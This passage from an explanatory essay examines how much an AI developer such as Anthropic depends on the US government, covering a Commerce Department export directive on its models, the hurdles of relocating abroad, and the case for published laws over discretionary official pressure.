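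Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer because the contract was tiny compared with its other business, but the Commerce Department forced two of its models off the market three months later. A developer that refuses to sell to the government is still subject to its regulation.

A developer that built its own power plants would not have to wait for a grid connection, but it would still need permits. It could also pay for much better security, though it would still need help from national security agencies to protect itself against the most capable states.

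The American government could stop a developer that moved abroad from taking its model along. The June directive required a licence for any export or transfer of Mythos and Fable, as Mayer Brown explains. Under an order like that, a developer couldn't lawfully send the weights to a new office in London without permission. Commerce lifted the directive, but it could issue another as soon as it learned of the move. Even abroad, the company would still face American controls on chips and, if it kept its American customers, American courts.

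A developer that moved abroad would need a new host country. Britain's electricity prices have already deterred OpenAI, and the United Arab Emirates accepted American conditions for its planned data centres. A company that found a willing country would depend on it for power, permits and protection, and would be less able to move again after spending billions there. But a small country might find it hard to control a company whose spending on computing exceeded the government's whole budget.

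### Would independent developers protect the public?

A developer that needs little from the government can more easily refuse its demands. Anthropic kept its limits when it stood to lose a Pentagon contract, but it made concessions within weeks when the Commerce Department took its newest models off the market. Those concessions may well have been good for the public, but a government could use the same pressure to get help with something unlawful.

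The reply is that a company free to refuse a bad government can also ignore a good one. Anthropic chose which organisations could use the first version of Mythos. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026) puts the number at 200 institutions in 15 countries. If the Financial Times is right, Anthropic later left out Britain's testers as well. These decisions affected how well countries could defend themselves, and voters in those countries had no say in them.

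Anthropic warned that models like Mythos were exceptionally dangerous, then played down the flaw in Fable by saying that other public models could do the same things. The law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that both statements can be the whole truth. The statements conflict less than the firm suggests, because Fable had safeguards that Mythos lacked, but a company that sells a model shouldn't be the only judge of how dangerous it is.

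Both arguments are sound, because they concern different kinds of dependence. Contracts, loans and lenient enforcement make a developer depend on the goodwill of particular officials, who can ask for something in return. A published law that requires developers to report accidents and lets a regulator stop dangerous tests makes them depend instead on rules that a court can enforce against either side. A developer could turn down every government contract and still have to obey that law. In June 2026 Anthropic didn't need the Pentagon's money, but no published rule specified when the Commerce Department could take its models off the market.
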